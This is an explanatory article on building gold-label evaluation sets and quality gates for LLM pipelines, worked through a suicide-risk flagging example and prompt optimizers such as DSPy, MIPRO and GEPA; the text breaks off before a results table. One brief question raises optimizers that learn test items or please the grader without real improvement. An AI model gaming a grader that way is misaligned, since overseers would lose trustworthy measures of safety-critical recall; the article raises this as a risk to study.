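# Gold-label evaluation sets for tuning and approving LLM systems: construction, coverage and quality thresholds

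## What a gold-label set is and the jobs it is given

A gold-label set is a collection of examples paired with answers, called gold labels, that a team treats as correct. Teams that build software on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude) use these sets to score their systems. They run the system on every example, compare each output with the gold label, and count the matches. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the gold label as the highest-quality reference available, usually the work of domain experts who apply written guidelines to a carefully chosen set of texts. Gold labels are also called "ground truth", but both names slightly overstate their reliability, since experts make mistakes and disagree.

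A gold set is used to test a pipeline, which consists of one or more LLM calls and the prompts, document retrieval, tools and ordinary code around them. The pipeline's builders can use the set to search for a better version, now often with an automated program, and to decide whether the resulting version is good enough to release. Much of the difficulty comes from using one set of labels for both.

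### The running example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a separate pipeline flags conversations in which the user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians have read 200 conversations and labelled 40 positive, meaning the user may be at risk, and 160 negative. Each label applies to a whole conversation because risk often emerges over several messages.

Anthropic runs a small classifier over conversations on Claude.ai, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with helplines and other resources. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with more parts. A light model reads each message along with the earlier turns, and a second model re-checks whatever the first one flags to rule out metaphor and exaggeration. If the second model confirms a risk, the pipeline sends the chatbot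 a clinical protocol. Five psychologists labelled 662 synthetic conversations to test the pipeline.

Forty positives in 200 is far more than a chatbot would meet in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At a similar rate, a random sample of 200 conversations would most likely include no positives, and the team would learn nothing about the cases it cares about. So the team deliberately adds positives to the set. Fang and colleagues recommend aiming for balance across labels in general, so that one common category does not dominate the score. This has a drawback, which is described below under precision.

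### One round of tuning

The team wants a better pipeline than the one in service, the incumbent. The team sets the 200 conversations aside and has the clinicians label another 300 for tuning, again with one in five positive.

It begins by running the incumbent on 100 of the new conversations, the feedback set. A grader then scores each output. In this example the grader is a few lines of code, because the output is either a flag or no flag and code can compare that with the label. (If the pipeline wrote replies to users, the grader would probably be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that marks outputs.) In several of the misses, the user never mentions suicide but talks about giving away belongings or asks who would look after the dog.

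An optimizer, which may be a program or an LLM agent, reads these failures and proposes a change, perhaps a new line in the prompt about indirect signs. An engineer can also do this by hand. The changed pipeline is called the candidate. The team runs the current pipeline and the candidate on the other 200 new conversations, called the selection set, and keeps whichever scores higher. The loop then starts again from the winning version, and it can repeat many times. Automated prompt tuning can take hundreds or thousands of evaluations in some cases, according to *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on hamel.dev.

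When the search stops, the team runs the final version on the original 200 conversations, the held-out set. Then it applies the gate, a rule that allows or blocks deployment according to the score. Here the pipeline must catch at least 90% of the positives, a minimum called the threshold, or the bar.

Labels are expensive, but keeping three separate sets gives the team one score that tuning and selection have not biased. The feedback set shapes the prompt directly, and a candidate may even contain phrases from its conversations. The selection set's text need not enter the prompt, but its scores decide which candidates survive, and among several equally good candidates, the one that happens to suit those 200 conversations will win. Fang and colleagues point out that this happens even though the underlying model never changes, because choosing the best of several scores is enough to bias the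 winning score upward. The held-out set has influenced neither the prompt nor the choice, so its score is free of that bias unless the team tunes further in light of the result and scores on the same 200 conversations again.

Names for the three sets vary, and the sets they refer to do not always match. Fang and colleagues call the stages Explore, Select and Evaluate, and give them roughly 10–20%, 40–60% and 20–30% of the labels. hamel.dev describes training, development and test sets for building an LLM judge, but uses the development set both to find errors that help improve the prompt and to help choose between versions. Fang and colleagues are stricter and want the list of candidates frozen before anyone scores them on the selection set, with no prompt changes afterwards. This rules out optimizers that write a new candidate after every selection score.

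### The basic measures

Suppose the final version flags 37 of the 40 positives in the held-out set and 8 of the 160 negatives. It misses 3 people who may be at risk and raises 8 false alarms. Five measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all conversations | 189/200 = 94.5% |
| Recall (true positive rate, sensitivity) | Flagged positives as a share of all positives | 37/40 = 92.5% |
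| False positive rate | Flagged negatives as a share of all negatives | 8/160 = 5% |
| True negative rate (specificity) | Unflagged negatives as a share of all negatives | 152/160 = 95% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | True positives as a share of everything flagged | 37/45 = 82% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics here, because 160 of the 200 conversations are negative and a pipeline that never flagged any would score 80%. Recall alone is also a poor target, since a pipeline that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall. hamel.dev therefore advises tracking the true positive and true negative rates together, and setting acceptable levels based on the consequences of each kind of error.

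Precision needs more care because it depends on how common positives are. If 1% of live conversations are positive, and the pipeline's recall and false positive rate stay as measured, then out of 10,000 conversations the pipeline flags about 92 of the 100 positives. It also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 negatives. Precision falls from 82% to about 16%, so most flags are false alarms. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports this calculation for a real crisis filter. About 99% of flags were correct on the test messages, half of which were crises, but the projected figure was about 72% at an assumed 2% crisis rate.

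Precision measured on a set with a higher share of positives than live traffic is a poor estimate of live precision until someone recalculates it for the live share. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the share of positives, but they can still change in live use because live conversations may be harder than the labelled ones.

### How much 40 positives can show

The recall of 92.5% comes from 40 conversations. Another 40 would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p measured on n examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.925 × 0.075/40), or about 4.2 percentage points.

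A confidence interval turns this into a range. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, at least about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A quick method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives 84% to just over 100%, but recall can't exceed 100%. The quick method works badly for small samples with scores near the top of the scale. The exact method uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. The lower end of its interval is the true recall at which catching 37 or more out of 40 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true recall at which catching 37 or fewer would be equally rare. That interval runs from about 80% to 98%.

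The 90% bar lies well inside that range, so the pipeline may be comfortably above the bar, or it may miss nearly one at-risk user in five. The measured 92.5% passes the gate as written but does not establish that the true recall is above 90%.

Only the 40 positive conversations count toward the recall estimate. The other 160 are used to estimate the false positive rate, which they place in a narrower range, between roughly 2% and 10%. The small number of positives is also why the team paid for 300 more labels. If it had divided the original 200 among the three sets and kept 30% for the final test, it would have had 12 held-out positives. Catching 11 of 12 is also about 92%, with an exact interval from about 62% to nearly 100%.

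The interval accounts only for chance variation in which conversations were sampled. It assumes that the 40 conversations are a random, independent sample of the positives the pipeline will process and that the clinicians labelled them correctly. If either assumption fails, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

### False pass and false block

A gate can pass a pipeline version that is truly below the bar (a false pass) or block one that is truly above it (a false block). These are errors about a whole version, whereas misses and false alarms are errors about single conversations.

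With 40 positives, a gold-label set will often pass a version whose true recall is below the bar or block one whose true recall is above it. A 90% bar means catching at least 36 of the 40. A version with a true recall of only 85% would pass by luck about 26% of the time, and one with a true recall of 92% would fail about 21% of the time. A higher bar reduces false passes but adds false blocks, so without more labels the team has to trade one against the other.

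A false pass and a false block harm different people. A false pass on recall harms at-risk users whose conversations go unflagged and who had no part in the decision. The team may never learn about them, because a missed conversation looks like an ordinary one unless someone reads it. A false block first affects the team, which faces a delay and another round of work. It can also harm users, so blocking is the cautious choice only if the version already in service is good enough. If the incumbent catches 80% of at-risk conversations and the blocked candidate would have caught 92%, the service misses an extra 12 out of every 100 for as long as the block lasts.

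The gate may also set a limit on false alarms, and the harm from a false pass on that limit depends on what a flag triggers. A banner of helplines and the feature announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) could not share a recall target, because their false alarms have such different effects. A needless banner is a small annoyance. In Trusted Contact, an automated detection leads ChatGPT to tell the user that it may notify a person the user has nominated. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they see a serious concern, the contact receives a message. A false alarm there takes up a reviewer's time even when the reviewer catches it, and one that gets past review frightens a friend or relative. Areias and colleagues add that the user may lose trust and disengage after an unnecessary escalation.

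### Four views of the set

People who work with gold sets disagree about what a gold set is. Some see it as a written standard that records the team's judgement of good and bad output case by case, so that people can apply it and argue with it. Others see it as a search signal, and judge it by whether its scores lead an optimizer to better pipelines. A third group sees it as statistical evidence, a sample from which the team infers how the pipeline will do on conversations nobody has labelled. A fourth group disagrees with all three, and holds that pipelines should be judged by live use and that a score on a fixed set can at most justify a trial.

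A person or a model still has to judge evidence from live use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) draws on 20,000 real conversations and uses an LLM judge to recheck transcripts from an AI therapist named Ash for suicide risk, whether or not the original detector flagged them.

In practice most teams hold some mixture of these views. They part on the following questions:

- Are the labels right? If two clinicians disagree about a conversation, a team writing a standard can appoint one of them to decide. For a team estimating recall, the disagreement remains a source of error in the score.
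- Do the examples cover what the pipeline will meet? A set built from known failures is useful for writing a standard and for steering a search, but it is not a random sample of anything.
- How much of the gain that a search reports on its selection set survives on held-out examples, and do stricter rules for accepting candidates close the gap?
- Can a language model supply the labels or the grades in place of clinicians, and how many human labels does it take to check that?
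- What happens when an optimizer learns the particular test items, or finds outputs that please the grader without being any better?
- Where should the bar be, and does a pipeline that clears it go on to do well with real users?

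## The set as a written standard: building it from observed failures

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar argue for treating a gold set as a written standard. Husain has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations as a consultant, Shankar has studied the subject at UC Berkeley, and together they have taught it to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Their main advice is to read outputs before writing the standard. A team that does the reverse will get the standard wrong, because people find out what they want from a system partly by seeing it fail.

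### Why the reading comes first

Programmers can predict many of the ways ordinary software fails, but an LLM accepts any text and can return any text, so tests written in advance will miss many real failures and cover some that never happen. The guide on hamel.dev gives the example of a support agent that transfers refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The agent would pass a test based on the policy, but only someone who reads a few of the conversations is likely to notice how frustrating the process is for the customer.

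A checklist also narrows attention. Reviewers who are busy ticking off eight items tend to overlook a ninth problem that nobody listed.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that people form their standards as they read outputs. In the study, nine practitioners built checks for an LLM that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. Two started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, and later decided that it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. The study was small and covered one task, but the participants built LLM products for a living and could not state their standard at the outset.

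Reading outputs can narrow attention too. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common in people's criteria once they could see outputs, perhaps because those outputs made certain problems feel more important. An easy precaution is to write down a few expectations before reading any outputs and treat them as a first draft, which Husain and Shankar's advice allows.

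### From traces to failure types

The method starts with a varied pool of traces. A trace is the complete record of one session, including the user's messages, the system's replies and every intermediate step. For the risk detector, the pool has to include conversations that the pipeline did not flag, because these contain all of the detector's misses and users seldom complain about a missing banner.

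A domain expert then reads the traces and writes a free-text note on anything that looks wrong. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call this open coding, a term from qualitative social research. They suggest noting the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. The expert should also note problems that are not the model's fault, such as a missing feature, and leave diagnosing the causes for later. A clinician reading the detector's traces might write "has found a home for the dog, no flag", "quoting a song, flagged" or "only worrying if you read the third and eleventh messages together".

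Next, the expert groups the notes into failure types and counts the notes in each. The groups for the notes above might be "indirect signs", "quotation and fiction" and "risk spread over several messages". An LLM can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. hamel.dev warns that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" in one group, although they need unrelated fixes.

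Some of these failures don't need a test at first. If the detector's prompt never mentioned indirect signs, the team should add a sentence about them and see which failures remain. Husain and Shankar reserve labor-intensive checks for failures that persist after the obvious fixes.

The team stops reading when new traces no longer add failure types or change the existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. A team that stops at around 100 traces will probably have found the main failure types but missed some rarer ones.

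A failure that affects one live conversation in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 randomly chosen traces. A failure that affects one in 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Saturation shows that the team has seen the common failures.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can find failure types, which complicates the advice to begin by hand. The study relied mostly on language models to build a list of failure types from 3,211 failed debates between LLM agents. When human annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 traces without seeing that list, 93.4% of the errors they noted fitted one of its fine-grained types. But those debates had known correct answers, which made failure easy to define, and there is no answer key for what a clinician wants from a risk flag.

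Husain (2026) reached a similar view after running conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant through an Anthropic tool that builds evaluations automatically. The tool recommended a check on call transfers before he had read any of the conversations, so he could not tell whether transfers were a real problem. But it was better at finding issues than the other automated approaches he had seen. It seems sensible to have models help search for issues and a person decide what counts as a failure.

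### One pass-or-fail check per type

Each failure type worth testing gets its own pass/fail check. The check can be code when a fixed rule identifies the failure, or an LLM judge when detecting it takes judgement. Husain disliked the call-transfer check partly because it combined four different failures. A team that also wants a single figure can report the share of examples that pass every check, alongside the separate results.

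The risk detector keeps its single code check, and the team divides the set by failure type into slices that it scores separately. Recall might be 60% on indirect signs and 98% on explicit statements, and the overall figure would not show the difference.

Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a scale of 1 to 5 because reviewers disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and drift towards the middle to avoid hard decisions. A binary verdict is also quicker and makes reviewers say what they would accept. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* adds that recall and the false positive rate can be calculated directly from binary verdicts, whereas a correlation between two sets of scores does not show how many bad outputs a grader would miss.

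hamel.dev also argues that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, which is doubtful as a general claim. If reviewers use a scale consistently, reducing it to pass or fail throws information away, and the team then needs more examples to detect the same improvement. The claim holds when the scores are so noisy that there is little information to lose.

Binary verdicts can also hide partial success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from 2026, recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Husain and Shankar would use three binary checks, one for each step, to get most of the same information. If the company responds differently to "may be at risk" and "needs help now", the detector could likewise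 have a separate label for each.

A written critique records the nuance that the verdict leaves out. In Husain's longer guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, the expert writes one beside each verdict, detailed enough for a new employee to follow. In one example, an assistant cancels a flight on request. Another reviewer might well have failed the assistant, but the expert passes it because it did what the user asked, and notes in the critique that it should have asked for confirmation first.

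### One expert or several

Because of that kind of disagreement, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one domain expert the final say, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. The expert can take advice, but having a single decision-maker keeps the standard consistent and avoids the delays of deciding by committee. They suspect that a product's scope is too broad if its team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction. They make an exception for large organisations and for products that span several domains or cultures.

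Several annotators are better than one because a single expert's mistakes go unnoticed. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's browser team, warns that an LLM judge built on one person's labels will inherit that person's biases. Two experts can expose a disagreement, and a third can settle it by majority. A team with only one expert can ask them to relabel a random 10% of the examples a week later without seeing the first labels, but this reveals only inconsistency and would miss a repeated error, such as consistently misreading teenage slang.

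Experts differ even after training. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised on shared examples and then independently marked the earliest step at which someone could have repaired a failed run. All three chose the same step 74% of the time.

For the risk detector, one lead clinician could reasonably be responsible for the labelling guide and the final decisions, while a second independently labels at least part of the set. The team can then see which decisions another clinician would have made differently.

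### How many examples to start with

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend different numbers of examples for different purposes. To discover failures, a team should start with 100 varied traces and annotate at least the first 30 itself. Suggestions from an agent before that point can bias the annotator's judgement. The 30 annotated traces also show the agent what the annotator cares about. The agent then searches the pool for similar cases, and a person accepts or rejects each one.

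The figure of 100 traces is a rule of thumb, and the team should keep reading for as long as it is learning something. The work involved has changed, though. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, told teams to review at least 100 traces but did not give an agent this role in the search.

A code check needs at least one example that should pass and one that should fail for every condition, plus the important edge cases. A check with one rule may need only a handful, because code gives the same answer every time and extra examples of the same kind add nothing.

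An LLM judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type, partly so the team can estimate how often the judge errs. Between 10% and 20% of the examples can appear in the judge's prompt, 40–45% guide its development, and the team holds back the remaining 40–45% for one final test. Husain and Shankar want 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each of the development and final test sets.

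The lower end of that range is too small, because 100 labels leave at most 45 examples for the final test, which needs at least 30 passes and 30 fails. It takes about 134 labels to reach that minimum in both sets, and 200 labels give each set 40 to 45 of each kind. Good examples of failures may also be scarce, so finding them adds to the work. If the company wanted judges for five types of failure in its chatbot's replies, it could need 500 to 1,000 labels, although one conversation can be labeled for several types.

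Anthropic's guide sets a lower starting figure of 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Anthropic's workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) starts with only ten cases and ends by using the set to block releases. Ten cases will catch a serious regression, but a system that fails one request in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence of quality.

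These figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. A set of 20 to 50 tasks is enough to begin improving an agent, while 100 to 200 labels are for measuring a judge's errors. Anthropic sets stricter requirements for each task than Husain and Shankar do. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on it, and its description should make clear everything the grader checks. In one benchmark, some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked a particular location. If a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task.

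It also recommends a reference solution for each task, meaning a known output that passes all the graders. This proves the task is solvable and the graders work. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

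The detector's gold labels are already the right answers, but two similar tests are worth running. The team can score the gold labels as if they were the pipeline's output and confirm that its code returns 100%. It should also check that each label follows from the conversation alone. A label fails this check if the clinician knew that the person was at risk only because of a later call to the helpline, since that call isn't in the pipeline's input.

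Anthropic and Husain and Shankar disagree about writing tests before the system can pass them. Anthropic recommends it, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and imagine different behaviour, and writing a test makes them choose one. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it, except for precise constraints such as never mentioning a competitor. Much depends on what the team can specify in advance. It could add "Flag an explicit statement of suicidal intent" to the set on the first day, but the examples about dogs and belongings had to come from reading.

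### Ten entries and a labelling guide

The team writes its labelling guide only after this reading. The guide is a short document that defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases, with an example for each rule. In the process Chrome for Developers recommends, experts agree on criteria before they label anything, but they still revise the criteria after disagreements.

The ten entries below are invented examples for the risk detector. Real entries would contain the whole conversation. "Version" means the version of the guide that the clinicians last used to check the label.

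| No. | Conversation, in brief | Label | Reason | Source | Slice | Date (2026) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has rehomed his dog and given away his records, and asks how to close a bank account | Positive | Several preparations for absence, with no other explanation | Live, missed | Indirect signs | 3 March | 1 |
| 2 | Says she has suicidal thoughts and asks whether to tell her sister | Positive | Direct statement | Live, flagged correctly | Explicit | 3 March | 1 |
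| 3 | Says an exam is "killing me" and wants a revision timetable | Negative | Figure of speech | Live, false alarm | Figurative | 4 March | 1 |
| 4 | Gives away furniture and rehomes a cat before moving abroad | Negative | The move explains it | Written by a clinician as a contrast to no. 1 | Indirect signs | 5 March | 1 |
| 5 | Asks how to help a friend who has talked about suicide | Negative | The label concerns the user, who shows no sign of risk | Live, false alarm | Third person | 5 March | 1 |
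| 6 | Describes a hopeless "friend", then slips into "I" | Positive | The user seems to be describing themselves | Live, missed | Third person | 6 March | 1 |
| 7 | Exhausted new parent would not mind not waking up, then asks about babies' sleep | Positive | A wish not to wake up counts (rule 6); disputed | Random unflagged | Passive wish | 20 March | 2 |
| 8 | Novelist wants help with a scene about a family after a suicide | Negative | Fiction, with nothing about the writer's own state | Live, false alarm | Fiction | 9 March | 1 |
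| 9 | Writes in Spanish that his family would be better off without him | Positive | Sees himself as a burden whose absence would help | Live, missed | Spanish | 10 March | 1 |
| 10 | Says after a break-up that it would be easier to be dead, then asks for a film to watch | Positive | Rule 6; negative under version 1 | Random unflagged | Passive wish | 20 March | 2 |

Two clinicians independently labelled entry 7, the borderline case. One chose positive because the user had expressed a wish not to wake up, while the other chose negative, reading the remark as a tired parent's figure of speech.

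They followed the procedure on hamel.dev and first asked which part of the guide had caused the disagreement. Version 1 defined a positive as a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or seems to be preparing to act, and it did not mention a wish to be dead without any intent to act on it. So they added rule 6, which counts such a wish as positive unless the user makes clear that it was a figure of speech. The second clinician accepted the rule but thought the practical question about sleep made that clear enough. The lead clinician decided on positive, because asking about a baby's sleep does not take back the wish. She did not consider the downside of a needless flag, since the label records whether the user may be at risk and the team can weigh that downside when it sets the gate.

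The record for entry 7 then contains:

- First labels: positive (clinician A), negative (clinician B)
- Cause of the dispute: version 1 had no rule on passive wishes
- Change to the guide: rule 6 added, version 2
- Final label: positive, decided by the lead clinician on 20 March, with her reason
- Other entries rechecked: all passive wishes; no. 10 changed from negative to positive

*Repair or Resample?* released its initial and final annotations together, with the evidence for each. Keeping both lets the team score disputed entries separately later. The set's version number matters because changing a label can change a score even when the pipeline stays the same. After any revision, the team has to rerun the incumbent on the new set before comparing it with a candidate.

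### What a set of known failures can measure

Critics object that a set built from known failures measures only known failures. An optimizer could fix all of them while an unnoticed failure gets worse.

Entries collected from the incumbent's failures also bias comparisons with a candidate. Suppose both catch 85% of at-risk conversations, but their misses are unrelated. If the team collects 20 conversations that the incumbent missed, the incumbent's original score on them is zero by construction, while the candidate will catch about 17, even though the two are equally good. Real pipelines share many of their misses, so the bias would usually be smaller, but it would still favour the candidate. The "source" column lets the team find these entries and exclude them from such comparisons.

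Husain and Shankar reply that the set is supposed to keep growing. They recommend reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and including some random traces in every batch so that unfamiliar failures can appear. Writing tests from imagination would not solve the problem either, since those tests would miss any failure nobody thought of.

This reply is good for fairly common failures but much weaker for the detector. If 1% of conversations are positive and the pipeline misses 7.5% of those, as in the earlier example, about one conversation in 1,300 is a miss. A clinician who reads 100 random conversations has roughly a 7% chance of finding even one miss. The team would have to search deliberately for likely misses, and such a search works best for the kinds of miss the team can already describe.

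Husain and Shankar largely accept the objection about measurement. They use the repeatable set to stop old failures from returning, and they estimate how often failures occur from samples of live traffic. For the detector, the entries from the incumbent's failures therefore belong in the feedback set and in a permanent test for old bugs. The 200 held-out conversations that decide whether the pipeline clears 90% recall need positives that the team found without regard to whether the incumbent caught them.

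## The set as a search signal: how optimizers use labelled examples

Examples that a team collects from its current system's failures are useful for improving a prompt, though they are poor evidence about recall. DSPy is an open-source framework for building LLM pipelines, and it includes a prompt optimizer called GEPA. The developers of both think that once a team has a metric and some labelled examples, a program should search for the prompts instead of people writing them by hand.

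### The case for compiling prompts

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi et al., 2023) compares writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand. Nobody sets weights that way, because a program that can measure errors finds better weights than a person can guess. In DSPy, the developer declares what each step of the pipeline takes in and returns, and the framework searches for the wording and examples that make a particular model perform the step well. The paper calls this search "compiling".

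The argument is strong partly because people are bad at predicting which prompt will work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested instructions on school maths problems. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy, "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, and a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", gave 49.4%.

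Newer models can be just as sensitive to small prompt changes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran its optimizer in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that lower scores. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. In most answers, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling it in. Someone proofreading that prompt would probably have missed the problem.

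The team can also reuse a gold set when it changes the model or adds a step. The old prompts may stop working, but the labels still apply, so the team can run the search again. The search usually needs labels only for the final output, so the clinicians don't have to decide what the first of two model calls should have written. Computing also costs little compared with expert time. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on their GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 mini across six tasks.

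Their results slightly weaken the case for recompiling, though. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points when reused unchanged, compared with 12 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

The bigger assumption is that the metric is right, and Husain and Shankar would say a team can't know that until it has read a lot of outputs. DSPy's documentation is broadly consistent with this view. It advises developers who dislike something about the results of their first few runs to reconsider whether they defined the task well and whether the metric needs changing.

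### A short history, 2022 to 2023

Newer optimizers have overtaken the three methods below, but each found a use for labelled examples that survives in current tools.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, a method that infers an instruction from labelled examples. APE gave a language model five input-output pairs and prompted it to suggest instructions that could have produced them. It then scored the suggestions on a small part of the training data, dropped the weak ones and scored the rest on more of it. The best instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks tested. Generating variations on the best instructions added little.

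In OPRO, a method by Yang and colleagues, a model wrote eight new instructions at each step after seeing the 20 best so far, with their scores, and three example problems. The scores came from about 260 of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2% on the test problems. That figure is slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test score. OPRO had no separate selection set by default, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy.

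DSPy ran the pipeline on training inputs and kept the runs whose final answer matched the gold label. It then added those runs, including their intermediate steps, to the prompt as demonstrations. Khattab and colleagues used 200 training and 300 development problems from GSM8K. GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% on the test problems with demonstrations generated by the pipeline, compared with 72.4% with reasoning written by people. Generating the demonstrations meant that people didn't have to write the reasoning, but it did not clearly improve accuracy.

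### MIPROv2: searching a fixed pool

Early DSPy searched for good sets of demonstrations mostly at random. MIPROv2 searches more deliberately and chooses instructions as well. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe its forerunner, MIPRO, which works like this:

1. The program runs the pipeline on training examples, keeps the successful runs, and makes several alternative sets of demonstrations for each step of the pipeline.
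2. A language model reads summaries of the data and of the pipeline's code, plus some successful runs, and writes several alternative instructions for each step.
3. The program picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations for each step and scores that combination on a small random batch of examples.
4. A statistical model uses the scores so far to estimate which choices tend to go with good results, and picks the next combination to try. This is Bayesian optimization.
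5. From time to time, the program scores the combination with the best average on the full set of examples. At the end it returns the best of the fully scored combinations.

MIPRO scored candidates on the training data, while MIPROv2 can score them on a separate selection set. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. With that many for each step, a two-step pipeline has 104,976 possible combinations. The statistical model makes the search manageable because a score for one combination is also evidence about every other combination that shares an instruction or set of demonstrations with it.

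The pool doesn't change once the search begins. If none of its instructions for the risk detector mentions indirect signs, no combination of them will, no matter how many misses show up in the scores.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 training examples, 500 development examples and up to 2,000 test examples, and ran each method five times on each task. MIPRO did best on five of seven tasks. Optimizing demonstrations usually helped more than optimizing instructions, but not when the task had rules that a few examples could not convey. In one such task, the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. The original prompt scored 6% on the test set. Optimizing demonstrations alone raised the score to 10.4%, instructions alone to 14.6%, and both together to 23.3%.

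The detector's labelling guide has rules like these. The rule on wishes to be dead is easier to write down than to convey through a handful of example conversations. Including whole conversations would also lengthen the prompt and make every call more expensive.

### GEPA: rewriting the prompt after failures

GEPA keeps writing new instructions throughout the search, in response to what has just gone wrong. It starts with the incumbent in a pool, scores it on the selection set, and then repeats these steps:

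1. It picks a candidate from the pool.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set (three examples in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments) and records the intermediate outputs, the scores and any written comments from the grader.
3. A language model reads the current prompt and these records, looks for the causes of success and failure, and rewrites the prompt for one step of the pipeline.
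4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it if the score has not gone up.
5. If the score has gone up, GEPA runs the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

For step 1, GEPA uses Pareto selection, because a search that always picks the current leader tends to get stuck refining one idea. It finds which candidates have the best score on each selection example, counting ties. A candidate can be picked if it is best on at least one example, unless another candidate is at least as good on every example and better on some. Candidates that are best on more examples are picked more often. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Pareto selection gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the leader and 5.1 for working from the top four.

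### One GEPA step on the risk detector

Suppose the incumbent flags 32 of the 40 positives in the selection set and leaves 152 of the 160 negatives unflagged. Accuracy is a poor guide when most conversations are negative, so the team scores the incumbent by averaging recall and the true negative rate, which gives 87.5%. Using this average is a small change to the published algorithm, which gives every example equal weight.

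GEPA picks the incumbent because it is the only candidate in the pool, then draws three conversations from the feedback set. The incumbent missed the man who has rehomed his dog, wrongly flagged the novelist, and correctly did not flag the user who is moving abroad, so it scores one out of three.

The grader's code copies the clinician's reason from the gold set into a comment on each result. The comment on the first conversation is "Missed. Several preparations for absence, with no other explanation." A language model reads the prompt, the three conversations and the comments, then adds two instructions to the prompt. The first is to flag several preparations for absence unless something such as a house move explains them. The second is to judge the writer's own state when the conversation is about fiction.

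The new version gets all three right, so GEPA runs it on the 200 selection conversations. It catches five positives that the incumbent missed and misses one that the incumbent caught, so it catches 36 of the 40 in total. It also avoids three of the incumbent's false alarms but raises five new ones, leaving 150 of the 160 negatives unflagged. Its score is 91.9%, and it joins the pool.

The incumbent also stays in the pool. It is right on six conversations that the new version gets wrong, and wrong on eight that the new version gets right. The two tie on the other 186, so GEPA is almost equally likely to pick either one next. At least one of them correctly labels 37 of the positives and 155 of the negatives, and a later rewrite might combine their strengths.

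A real log in DSPy's *GEPA for Privacy-Conscious Delegation* follows the same pattern. The task is to get help from an outside model without revealing personal details. One rewrite raised the batch score from 2 out of 3 to 3 out of 3 and the selection score on 225 examples from 79.8% to 84.3%. Taking the better of the two versions on each example would have given 90%.

### GEPA's published gains

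Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 mini, in percent:

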